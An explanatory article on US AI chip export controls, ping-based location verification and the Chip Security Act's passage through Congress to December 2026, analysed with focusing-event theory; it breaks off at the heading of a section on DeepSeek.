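# Events that shift political support for AI chip governance requirements

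## AI chips, export controls and what counts as a focusing event

AI chips are processors used in data centres to train and run large artificial intelligence models. The best known are Nvidia's H100, H200 and Blackwell series. The United States restricts their export to China, and since 2025 Congress has also debated chip governance requirements, which are legal duties for the chips or the firms exporting them to have some means of checking or limiting where, by whom or for what the chips are used. The leading proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 to expose diversion, the movement of an exported chip to a place or user that its licence or the rules do not allow.

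Accounts of the debate over AI chip governance often attribute changes in it to events, such as a startling Chinese AI model, a smuggling indictment or a scandal at a supplier. Testing those claims requires some knowledge of what the chips can do, which controls are already in force, and what political scientists have learned about how shocks lead to new laws.

### Compute and the controls on it

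Training a large model takes an immense number of simple calculations, mostly multiplication and addition. An ordinary processor performs a few calculations at once, while an AI chip performs thousands. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applies the term "AI chip" to graphics processing units (GPUs), which began as hardware for video games; field-programmable gate arrays, whose circuits a buyer can reconfigure; and certain application-specific integrated circuits, which do one kind of job.

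Developers link thousands of these chips together and call the resulting computing power "compute". The number of chips matters because a training run that takes 10,000 chips three months would take 100 chips 25 years, even with no loss of efficiency. Better algorithms and data can get more out of the same chips, but governments have little hope of keeping algorithms from crossing borders. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects with serial numbers, and few companies make the best ones.

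The controls began in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia later designed weaker chips for Chinese buyers, including the H20. The US government blocked H20 sales in 2025, then let them resume that year. Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China* reports that officials were also discussing ways to track chips when sales resumed. In December 2025, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*, the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the stronger H200, with a 25 per cent fee. On 16 November 2026, the administration turned to remote access, the use of chips over a network by a customer in another country. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*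 describes the new rule as a limit on Chinese firms' remote use of advanced Nvidia chips.

A fairly simple ban has become a system of licences with conditions that somebody has to check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that the H200 conditions are hard to audit once the chips are in China. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, had already said that neither exporters nor Commerce officials reliably knew what happened to chips after sale.

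### From paperwork to kill switches

A mild requirement can involve only record-keeping. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose tracing a random sample of chips through contracts, bills of lading and the receiving logs of the final data centre. These documents show where the chips officially went, but checking them would not expose a good forgery. The chips also soon become hard to trace, because Nvidia sells partly through server builders and a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Under current law, Nvidia is liable for a reseller's diversion only if it had "knowledge" of the plan, although BIS guidance forbids exporters from deliberately avoiding such knowledge. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of document checks as low. They rate know-your-customer checks, in which the exporter investigates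 who owns and controls the buyer, as medium, because these can reveal a front company before a sale but cannot track the chips afterwards.

An inspector learns much more by visiting the data centre and reading the serial numbers. Site visits are rated highly, but they are also the most intrusive and labour-intensive option. Inspectors can still be fooled. A 2026 federal indictment alleges that smugglers filled racks with dummy servers bearing copied serial-number stickers. Live video tours cost less, but someone could show the inspector synthetic footage.

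Another idea in the same paper is the random return request. BIS would name a chip by serial number and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby US embassy or consulate, which is hard to do if the chip is secretly in another country. Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden would be small, since data centres swap out faulty chips anyway. They cite a study of 1,056 controlled GPUs in which the operator replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. The embassy would still need secure storage and staff able to spot a swapped serial number. BIS is also short of money and modern technology, and Avellar and Grunewald think even the $450 million the administration requested for fiscal year 2027 would not be enough.

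Location verification uses software instead of a visit to check at intervals that a working chip is roughly where it should be, for example by timing its replies to a server at a known place. The method can cover thousands of chips continuously and cheaply. It doesn't show who is using a chip or for what, and it doesn't work on a chip that is still in its crate.

The check is of little use unless the reply comes from the right chip, so the designs rely on attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity or the state of its software. Manufacturers embed a unique secret key in each chip, which lets a verifier tell a genuine reply from an impostor's. Rules could also require a chip to attest that nobody has replaced its approved firmware. Attestation alone does not reveal a chip's location or the name of its user. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location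 Verification*, note that an adversary with physical access to the chip might extract the key, after which a machine in Malaysia could reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen. They propose identifying each GPU by quirks of its hardware instead, and report up to 100 per cent re-identification, though only in small-scale tests.

The measures described so far only supply information, whereas geofencing and kill switches can stop a chip from working. Geofencing slows or stops a chip when its estimated location is outside a permitted area. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) raises this possibility alongside plain location checks. A kill switch lets someone disable the chip remotely. Both may act on wrong information, so a faulty location estimate could shut down a lawful customer's chips, and a remote off-switch is an obvious target for a hacker or a hostile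 government. Nvidia rejects such features outright. The Chip Security Act does not require them, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes a clause that rules out reading it as requiring a kill switch or geofencing. Much of the public dispute over chip tracking has nonetheless been about kill switches.

The most far-reaching option is a chip that can prove what it computed, for example that it took no part in a training run above an agreed size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses one such design, a secure processor attached to the AI chip to enforce rules on its use, and notes that a strong version would make location verification unnecessary. If a verifier can trust what a chip does, its location matters much less.

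### How a ping locates a chip

The usual form of location verification comes from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Grunewald also works at IAPS, so the think tank's favourable ratings of the method come from the method's own proponents. A landmark server, a trusted machine at a known address, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its embedded key and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

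Physics supplies the rest. Light in glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to go out and come back, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* from server to chip cannot exceed half of what light covers in that time:

*d* ≤ (200 × *t*) / 2 = 100 × *t* kilometres

A round trip of 10 ms therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server.

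A chip licensed for Johor, in southern Malaysia, could be pinged from a landmark across the strait in Singapore. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is nearly 2,000 km away, so a signed reply within 10 ms rules out all of China. If the reply takes 25 ms, the chip could be anywhere within 2,500 km, which includes Hainan, but it could also still be in Johor on a congested line. Only a fast reply proves that the chip is near. This helps the verifier, because a smuggler who delays the signal only widens the area in which the chip might be, as Dorsey (2026) points out in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. But a rule based on pings must also specify what happens when a chip answers late or not at all. Avellar and Grunewald would send an inspector, or at least start with a video call.

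Using several landmarks narrows down the chip's possible location. Servers in Singapore, Bangkok and Jakarta would each give a circle that contains the chip, so the chip must lie where the circles overlap.

The location estimate is less precise in practice than the formula alone would give, because cables follow coasts and roads instead of straight lines, routers hold packets in queues, and the chip needs a moment to compute its signature. Each millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the radius. If switching and signing took 3 ms of a 10 ms round trip, the chip is within 700 km, but a verifier who cannot prove that delay has to keep the limit of 1,000 km. Repeating the ping many times and keeping the fastest reply reduces the queueing delay but not the delay from indirect cable routes.

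A verifier could shrink the circle by converting delay into distance at a speed calibrated to ordinary internet traffic, say 60 km per millisecond of round trip instead of 100, but the chip would then no longer be guaranteed to lie inside it. Someone with a private, nearly straight fibre line could answer from 900 km away in 9 ms, and the calibrated formula would place the chip within 540 km. This seems to be the weakness Avellar and Grunewald have in mind when they warn that unused "dark" fibre and fast interconnects could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. They add that an adversary who gained control of a landmark server could falsify the timings.

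Published figures for accuracy differ, and some are better sourced than others. The most widely circulated in late 2026 is "about 20 miles at best", which is attributed to CSET. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) took the figure from another outlet, Tech Times, and CSET's own summary of its research does not include it. In that summary, CSET rates pings as more cost-effective than physical inspections and concludes that a ping system supplemented by a small number of inspections would probably be the most effective approach. Two supporters of the Chip Security Act give larger figures. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says within about 50 miles, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median of about 60 miles.

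These numbers conflict less than they seem to. At 100 km per millisecond of round-trip time, 20 miles (32 km) corresponds to 0.32 ms and 60 miles (97 km) to just under 1 ms. The best case and the median therefore differ by about two thirds of a millisecond, a delay that a few routers can easily add. Getting near 20 miles requires a landmark close to the data centre and almost no added delay along the way.

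Any of these figures is accurate enough for the main purpose of the controls, which is telling Malaysia from China. The Foundation for American Innovation also claims "near perfect country-level accuracy", which is too generous because Singapore and Johor lie within 20 miles of each other and a site in northern Vietnam may be close to the Chinese border. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* says border regions need finer methods. Pings also cannot distinguish two neighbouring data centres, and they give the same result whether the customer logging in is a Malaysian bank or a Chinese laboratory.

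Satellite navigation is a poor alternative to pings because its signals do not get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Cost is not much of an obstacle to pings. IAPS puts the firmware work at under $1 million and the network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each. Engineers have shown a rudimentary version working on H100s, and Nvidia has since built its own tracking service. Estimates of the time needed differ widely. IAPS has suggested that six months could be enough, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows two to four years. The gap may partly reflect different goals, since a software update that catches careless resellers is a smaller job than a system that withstands a state's efforts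 to defeat it.

### Focusing events and policy windows

A workable method and a known problem can coexist for years without producing a law. The most influential explanation comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who described policymaking as three more or less separate streams. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to regard as needing action. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists have drafted and debated. The politics stream includes elections, the public mood and who chairs which committee. Occasionally, a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political situation coincide, briefly opening a policy window in which an advocate with good timing can get a law through. A crisis or a change of government can open the window.

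Kingdon used the idea of a crisis loosely, with examples ranging from disasters to powerful symbols and even a politician's personal experience. In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland made the idea narrow enough to test. He defined a potential focusing event as sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that harm falls on a definable place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. This last condition matters because officials who learn of a problem months before their critics can prepare a response or play it down.

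Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, examined earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and reported that most such events change which issues dominate debate in their field. What happens next varies with the kind of event and with who is already organised around the subject. After a disaster, some groups work to expand the issue and others to contain it. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 is the textbook example of a disaster leading to legislation. Congress had argued over oil-spill liability since the 1970s, so there were already drafts and advocates, and the Oil Pollution Act passed the following year. When no organised group has a proposal ready, attention tends to fade before anyone writes one.

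Birkland and Schwaeble, in *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, stress that many events lead to no change, and that the same kind of event can have different effects at different times and in different fields. In a workshop paper, Birkland (2018) wrote that an event gives better arguments to people who already want a particular policy. This fits lobbying over technology rather well, because after an event advocates can point to something that has happened instead of relying on a forecast.

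Theories of this kind explain change more easily than they explain its absence. To explain the absence, Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), a review of Kingdon's framework and its critics, draws on Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. They argued that many fields spend long periods under a "policy monopoly", a settled arrangement that controls how people define the issue and which institutions may handle it. Policy changes little until that arrangement breaks down. Export controls can be read as a policy monopoly. For decades they were a technical matter between Commerce officials and exporters, and a bill in which Congress prescribes what the exported goods must be able to do intrudes on that arrangement.

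Most events in the chip debate fit Birkland's criteria rather poorly. A smuggling indictment is news to the public but not to the prosecutors and officials who have worked on the case for a year. The harm is a possible future loss of military or technological advantage, and it isn't concentrated in a particular town or group of victims who might campaign for a response. Based on his findings, one would expect these events to have small effects that depend heavily on organised advocates.

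### Toshiba–Kongsberg, 1987

One event in the history of export controls comes much closer to the definition of a focusing event. In 1987 Congress learned that Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group Toshiba, had sold the Soviet bloc milling machines for shaping submarine propellers between 1982 and 1984. The Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg was also involved. The sales broke the rules of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated their controls. President Reagan described nine-axis milling machines and numerical controllers that went into a Soviet programme to make submarines quieter, and so harder to find (Reagan Library, 1987). The focusing event was the disclosure rather than the sales, which had done their damage years earlier.

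The propeller scandal broke as Washington was preparing to loosen its export controls. According to *Multinational Monitor* (1987), a National Academy of Sciences study published in January 1987 claimed that the controls cost the economy 188,000 jobs and $9 billion a year with little gain in security. In April the House passed a trade bill with major reforms to make the controls less restrictive. The scandal followed, and that autumn *Multinational Monitor* wrote that it had weakened the push for reform and might move policy back toward a hard line.

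Members of Congress proposed a series of bills to punish the two companies. The Los Angeles Times' *5 House Republicans Cite Toshiba Sales, Call for Sanctions* reported that five House Republicans demanded trade sanctions in November and alleged much wider illegal sales. Representative Duncan Hunter attributed his information to US agencies that he would not name. Reagan opposed the sanctions bills, arguing that the fault lay in weak national control systems, which allied governments had to repair, and that punishing two firms would not fix them. Japan made a similar case. The Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba* reported that Japan had doubled the number of investigators watching sensitive exports, and that a Tokyo court had given two executives suspended sentences and fined Toshiba Machine $15,000. The small fine probably did little to calm Congress.

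The sanctions still became law when Reagan signed the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act in August 1988. On 27 December he issued the executive order (Reagan Library, 1988) that carried out section 2443 of the act, which restricted federal purchases from Toshiba and Kongsberg. But the act kept much of the loosening of export controls that Congress had planned before the scandal. Almendron's *The Return of Export Controls*, a repost of an essay on the history of the controls, finds it remarkable, given the outrage, that any of those reforms survived. It says the affair nearly stopped the bill from passing, prolonged the dispute over it and forced heavy revision.

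A vivid betrayal by named firms, with a military harm anyone could understand, led to a penalty for those firms over the president's objection, but it did not reverse the direction of the wider law. Judging the event's influence requires looking at both the sanctions and the reforms, because its effect looks too large from the sanctions alone and is invisible in the reforms. The outcome also matters for chips because punishing a company for a past diversion is a different remedy from requiring every exporter to detect future ones, and anger makes it easier to win votes for the punishment.

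### Tests of influence

A bill that advances soon after a scandal may have advanced for other reasons. Congress documents its work fairly well, and several types of records help show whether the scandal influenced the bill or the timing was a coincidence.

Bill introductions are the easiest to date, but on their own they are weak evidence that an event shifted support, because staff may spend months on a draft and hold it back for a suitable news day. In that case the event mostly affected the timing. Cosponsors are better evidence, particularly members who join after the event, come from the other party or had stayed away from earlier versions. Votes show how broad support is, but a lopsided vote is little evidence of who changed their mind. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act unanimously in March 2026, for example, but the tally alone cannot show whether any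 member would have voted differently a year earlier.

Changes to a bill's text deserve more weight. If an event exposes a particular gap and the next version of the bill closes it, the change is unlikely to be a coincidence. A bill can also become weaker when an industry wins exemptions while public attention is elsewhere. Changes of position by firms or the White House are similarly valuable evidence, because a public reversal has drawbacks for whoever makes it. But a company may offer a voluntary measure in the hope of avoiding a compulsory one, so the timing of such an offer has to be compared with the schedule of hearings and votes.

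The last test is whether the step was already planned, and it rules out many claims in the chip debate. BIS had put location checks into an earlier licensing scheme, the National Validated End User authorisation, which required applicants to be able to verify that chips had not left the destination country. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* notes that the scheme explicitly mentioned delay-based methods. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 then called on the government to explore location verification, two months after Cotton had introduced his bill. The idea therefore predates any event of 2026. Such an event might still have brought in a cosponsor, made a clause stricter or won over an opponent, and each of those leaves a dated record.

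## The Chip Security Act from 2025 to the 2026 defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act as S. 1705 in early May 2025. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a similar House bill, H.R. 3447, a week later. Over the next nineteen months, the bill gained supporters in both parties, while its central requirement became slower to take effect and less strict.

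### The bill as introduced

The House bill had eight sponsors, four from each party. They included the chairman and the senior Democrat of the House select committee on China and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Foster, a physicist who had designed chips before entering politics, said the technical tools already existed.

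Reuters described the bill as a response to accumulated reports, some of them its own, that controlled chips were reaching China, and named no single incident as the trigger. The Trump administration had also rescinded a Biden-era rule on the worldwide flow of AI chips without announcing a replacement. The week the bill was introduced in the House, the president was in the Middle East announcing deals to send chips there. This probably made it easier to argue for a check on exported chips, because more of them were about to go abroad under fewer rules.

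Under the original 2025 bill, the Commerce Department would have 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Licence holders would have to report promptly if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, a summary of Cotton's bill, also describes a second stage. Commerce and the Defense Department would spend up to a year studying stronger mechanisms, including workload verification, which means checking what a chip is computing. Commerce could then require the mechanisms it found appropriate within another two years, so workload verification could become mandatory, but only after the study.

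### The July 2025 draft and the AI Action Plan

House drafters were rewriting the bill by 15 July 2025, the date on the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025). An ANS, or amendment in the nature of a substitute, replaces the whole text of a bill. The draft shows most of the edits, with old and new wording side by side.

The draft doubled the deadline from 180 days to one year. It also required exporters to sell chips "secured by" a security mechanism, rather than "outfitted with" one. An inspector's visit to a data centre could meet the new wording without anything being built into the chip, and the draft listed on-site audits and company certifications as acceptable mechanisms alongside pings. The planned study appears to have dropped workload verification and methods for altering the functions of illicitly acquired chips. The draft also replaced the original's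 instruction that Commerce develop requirements for stronger mechanisms with incentives, possibly including faster licensing, although a later clause still obliged Commerce to impose any mechanism it judged appropriate.

The draft that gave exporters more time and more choice also sharpened the language about smuggling in one place. A new entry in the list of findings at the front calls illegal diversion, particularly to China, "a significant and growing issue".

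Later that month the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended exploring location verification. The recommendation was not binding, and the plan left open whether the checks should ever be compulsory. It helped the bill's sponsors politically because Republicans could now present a new duty on American exporters as the president's own policy. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee, did so at the bill's next formal step eight months later, when he said that it advanced the plan "by implementing location verification".

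### A unanimous committee

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026 by a vote of 42–0, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) lists the bill among 20 measures, on subjects from Taliban restrictions on women to biotechnology.

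The sponsors again pointed to accumulating cases. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, spoke of "continuously seeing examples of Chinese espionage, theft, and diversion", and *UNANIMOUS*, from the Office of Representative Bill Huizenga, cited ongoing reports of smuggling. Huizenga also said that the bill had benefited from the administration's technical assistance and industry feedback, which is about the most direct acknowledgement in the record of who helped shape the text between the first version and the vote.

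*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version, which kept the one-year deadline and required a mechanism that could, "to the maximum extent practicable", reliably show whether a chip had gone illegally to a destination of concern. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, assumes that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association lengthened the deadlines. Huizenga's remark about industry feedback makes this guess plausible but does not identify who asked for which change.

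### The June 2026 text

Three months after the vote, Huizenga tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) is longer than the original bill, and its main clauses are very different.

| Clause | Original bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timetable | Location verification required within 180 days | Report to Congress at 210 days, proposed rule at 270 days, final rule within one year |
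| Purpose of the mechanism | To verify a chip's location | To verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern |
| Accepted means | Location verification built into the product | Audits, company attestations, pings, or other means that Commerce approves |
| Reports of diversion | Licence holders must report credible information | The final rule "may" include a duty to report |
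| Stronger mechanisms | Study within one year, covering workload verification | Study within two years, with no mention of workload verification |

If the president signed the defence bill on 18 December 2026, exactly a year after he signed the previous one, the original timetable would require Commerce to mandate location verification by 16 June 2027. Under the June 2026 text, Commerce would have to report its study to Congress by 16 July 2027, a month after that deadline, then propose a rule by 14 September and issue a final rule by 18 December.

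The report also affects how much the final rule can demand. The committee's version required mechanisms to the "maximum extent practicable", but the June amendment requires them only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in that report, which Commerce itself writes. If Commerce disliked the law, it could weaken the rule by recommending little, though the rule must still require some mechanism that gives reliable verification.

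In the amendment, "attestation" means a company's periodic assurance that all its chips are accounted for, not a cryptographic statement that a chip generates about itself. The company must be based in the United States, be a subsidiary of one that is, or be an entity that Commerce considers reliable. For US companies and their subsidiaries, Commerce must also be satisfied that they keep continuous and secure control over the chips, including during repair and disposal. An American cloud company could probably meet this condition at a data centre it runs in Johor without pinging any chips. A small reseller that ships servers to a customer's building would have more trouble and might need audits or pings. The amendment lets Commerce vary requirements by region and company according to the risk of diversion.

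The amendment narrows the duty further by focusing on destinations of concern, which it defines as countries under a US arms embargo plus any others that Commerce names. The original reporting duty covered a chip found anywhere other than the place on its licence. Moving a chip from an approved site in Malaysia to an unapproved one in Thailand would have triggered the original duty, but would not obviously trigger the new one.

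Some clauses became tougher. Commerce could choose to include a reporting duty that applies whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still where it may lawfully be, after reasonable time for repairs. The original duty started only when a licence holder obtained credible information, so a missing signal from a chip was not enough to trigger it. The June version also lets Commerce demand records from anyone involved in the design, manufacture, sale, physical security or distribution of an exported chip, whereas the July 2025 draft covered only companies with an export licence or similar authorisation. Commerce could use those records to keep a register of every covered chip's location and current user.

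The amendment also includes a waiver that would let Commerce suspend any requirement after making three findings: that the mechanisms unduly burden US competitiveness, that they conflict with national security interests, and that existing export-control powers have not dealt with the problem of rival foreign chips outside the rules. Commerce would have to consult the State, Defense and Energy Departments and send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days beforehand, but the clause would not let those departments or Congress block the waiver. The July 2025 draft had a more demanding first step, requiring Commerce to extend US controls to the foreign chips and then show that this had not worked.

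### What the rules of construction rule out

Both House texts include rules of construction, which are clauses on how officials and courts should read the rest of a law. Under the June version's rules, the section does not direct Commerce to require any mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that would meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity. The section also does not direct Commerce to require a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware.

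The limit on hardware changes steers exporters toward software and firmware. If an existing chip already holds a suitable key, exporters could add a ping response through an update, without manufacturers having to redesign the chip. But Commerce could not use the act to require chips that protect their keys better.

These clauses limit what Congress orders but do not stop Commerce from acting under other authority. Another rule in the same list preserves the department's existing enforcement powers. A future administration that wanted geofencing would therefore need a different legal basis. Supporters can accurately say that the bill does not mandate a kill switch, but it does not ban one either.

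The remaining rules reduce the number of affected companies. A contract manufacturer has no duties unless it also designs the chip. Products not designed or marketed for AI data centres are exempt, as are chips inside the United States.

### More supporters for a looser requirement

By mid-June 2025, Cotton had three cosponsors: Democrats Maggie Hassan and Brian Schatz and Republican Cynthia Lummis. PolicyRisk's dated list shows no others until Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, joined on 11 September. Pete Ricketts, David McCormick and Christopher Coons joined within six days of each other in the autumn, followed by Josh Hawley in December and Elizabeth Warren and Kevin Cramer in February 2026. That made six Republican and four Democratic cosponsors. Most of the growth came after the House had begun to loosen the text.

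The senators signed on to Cotton's bill, which still had the 180-day deadline, so their support doesn't show that the looser House text won them over. They may have known of the House draft and expected the final law to resemble it, or they may just as well have wanted the stricter version. The House record is better evidence that loosening the bill gained support, because the 42 votes were for the revised text and Huizenga acknowledged the administration's and industry's help with it. However, no committee voted on the original, so the number of votes the revisions gained is unknown.

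The June changes were probably aimed at chip companies, administration officials and the congressional leaders who decide what goes into a defence bill. They are harder to explain as a way of winning votes in the Foreign Affairs Committee, which had already approved the bill unanimously.

### The defence bill as a vehicle

The NDAA sets policy and authorises spending for the US armed forces. The Armed Services Committee in each chamber writes a version, negotiators reconcile the two, and the House and Senate vote on the final text. Congress has passed the bill every year for half a century, so members try to attach unrelated proposals to it. A measure that might not get its own floor vote for years can become law as part of a bill that few members want to defeat.

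The package also makes a veto harder. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wanted more defence spending and continued funding for the war with Iran. A president might therefore accept a clause he dislikes once the bill reaches his desk, but the White House can try to get the clause removed before then.

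Banks's GAIN AI Act would have required companies to offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The provision had supporters in both parties, ArcaMax reports, and the Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of its defence bill. Nvidia then led a lobbying campaign, with White House backing, to remove it, according to Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland. Banks later told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists against the bill. Those figures are Banks's own, but Huang had publicly called the bill "detrimental" to the United States.

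Negotiators removed the limit on Nvidia's sales to China from the final defence bill, even though the Senate had voted for it and it had support from both parties. Trump signed the bill on 18 December 2025. The law still contained new restrictions on American investment in Chinese technology, as Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026) explains. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, celebrated those restrictions in Fox Business' *Scott pushes 'aggressive posture against China'*.

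### The failed House amendment

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the next defence bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June 2026, after 14 hours of debate, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Armed Services Committee advances $1.15 trillion NDAA after 14-hour debate* (2026). The House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments the House may consider, then adopted a structured rule for the bill, under which members could offer on the floor only the amendments printed in the committee's report.

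More than 300 amendments got through, according to E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments*, but Huizenga's chip security amendment was apparently not among them. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists floor amendments numbered up to 320, and its only entry for Huizenga is about sharing missile technology with Australia and Britain. No entry resembles his chip proposal, but amendment 43 is missing from the list, so this is not quite proof.

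Mast's proposal to require export licences for certain chips was also left out. The House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026) lists 37 sponsors for it, 33 Republicans and four Democrats, including the chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee and its senior Democrat, but the proposal does not appear on the Cloakroom's list either. House Republicans (2026) announced the passage of the defence bill on 23 July. Neither proposal received a floor vote, despite near-unanimous committee support and an unusually long list of sponsors. The Rules Committee's reasons for leaving them out are not on record.

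### The Senate package

By then the three main chip bills had another route to passage. *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news item of 15 July reposted on the senator's website, reported that the Senate manager's amendment would include them. A manager's amendment is a package of agreed changes assembled by the senators who steer a bill through debate. Inclusion indicates support from senior members without requiring a separate vote on each part.

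The Chip Security Act's two companions were the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress more oversight of advanced chip exports. It would also restrict Chinese firms' remote use of such chips in other countries. The MATCH Act would have US officials press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to limit sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and then impose American controls on foreign suppliers. Those suppliers would need US permission to service restricted tools, whereas an earlier version banned servicing them.

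Inclusion in the package did not mean the Senate had voted on the Chip Security Act. The day before the news item appeared, Democrats had blocked the start of debate on the defence bill because of the Iran war and the bill's cost. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the bill passed by the full House with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. The 42–0 committee vote remained the best formal measure of support for the Act. The think tank American Compass and two other conservative groups cited committee votes when they wrote to House leaders in late August.

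The groups asked Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise to keep all three bills in the final text. Semafor reported that the White House opposed the proposals. The administration had said publicly in July 2025 that location verification was worth exploring and had helped with the House drafting, but it had not endorsed making verification a legal requirement.

By 11 November, Democrats had won control of the next Congress, and a scandal over Nvidia and the Singapore firm Megaspeed was in the news. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that sponsors of all three bills were calling for them to be included in the defence bill and that Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, would work to keep them in. The White House still had not endorsed the measures, but it had supplied technical comments on the MATCH Act and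 new wording for the AI Overwatch Act, a change from its effort to remove GAIN a year earlier.

### Tim Scott's approval

The Armed Services Committees write the defence bill, but the Senate Banking Committee handles legislation on export controls, so the consent of its chairman, Tim Scott, mattered. House and Senate leaders had already approved attaching the three measures when Scott agreed on 3 December 2026. Eastland's sources described him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that he had signalled support for the first time. He gave his final approval shortly before opening a televised hearing with Huang.

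The election, as well as the scandal, could explain the timing of Scott's approval. Warren was due to take over the Banking Committee in January (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*), and Jeffries was to become Speaker on 3 January. Warren supported all three bills, so a refusal by Scott might have delayed them by only a few months and let Democrats write a stricter version. His approval did improve the bill's prospects, but it came from a senator who was about to lose the power to block the bill and who had called for an "aggressive posture against China" a year before.

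Comparing the Chip Security Act with GAIN is similarly difficult. The Act's looser requirement may have reduced opposition, since having to account for exported chips costs Nvidia less than losing the sale. But the AI Overwatch Act, Banks's successor to GAIN, directly prohibits some sales and also got through the negotiations, which suggests that concessions to exporters were not the whole explanation. The 2026 negotiations also differed from those of 2025 because of the election, the scandal and the White House's participation in drafting.

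Eastland's sources said that the three bills had undergone "minimal changes" in the final talks. If they are right, the scandal improved the Chip Security Act's chances without restoring the 180-day deadline or adding stronger technical demands. The final text had not been published by 4 December 2026, so the deadlines and accepted mechanisms were still uncertain. Both chambers still had to vote on the defence bill and the president had to sign it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace that the chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing was as much as 65 per cent, and he expected concessions before they did.

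## DeepSeek's models and the push for tighter chip controls

On 20 January 2025, less than four months before the Chip Security Act, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that appeared to match leading American systems at a fraction of the cost. The release was the first event said to have moved Congress toward chip tracking. The House Select Committee on China, which Representative John Moolenaar chairs, later presented the Act as a response to its findings about DeepSeek's chips.

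### V3, R1 and the alarm of January 2025

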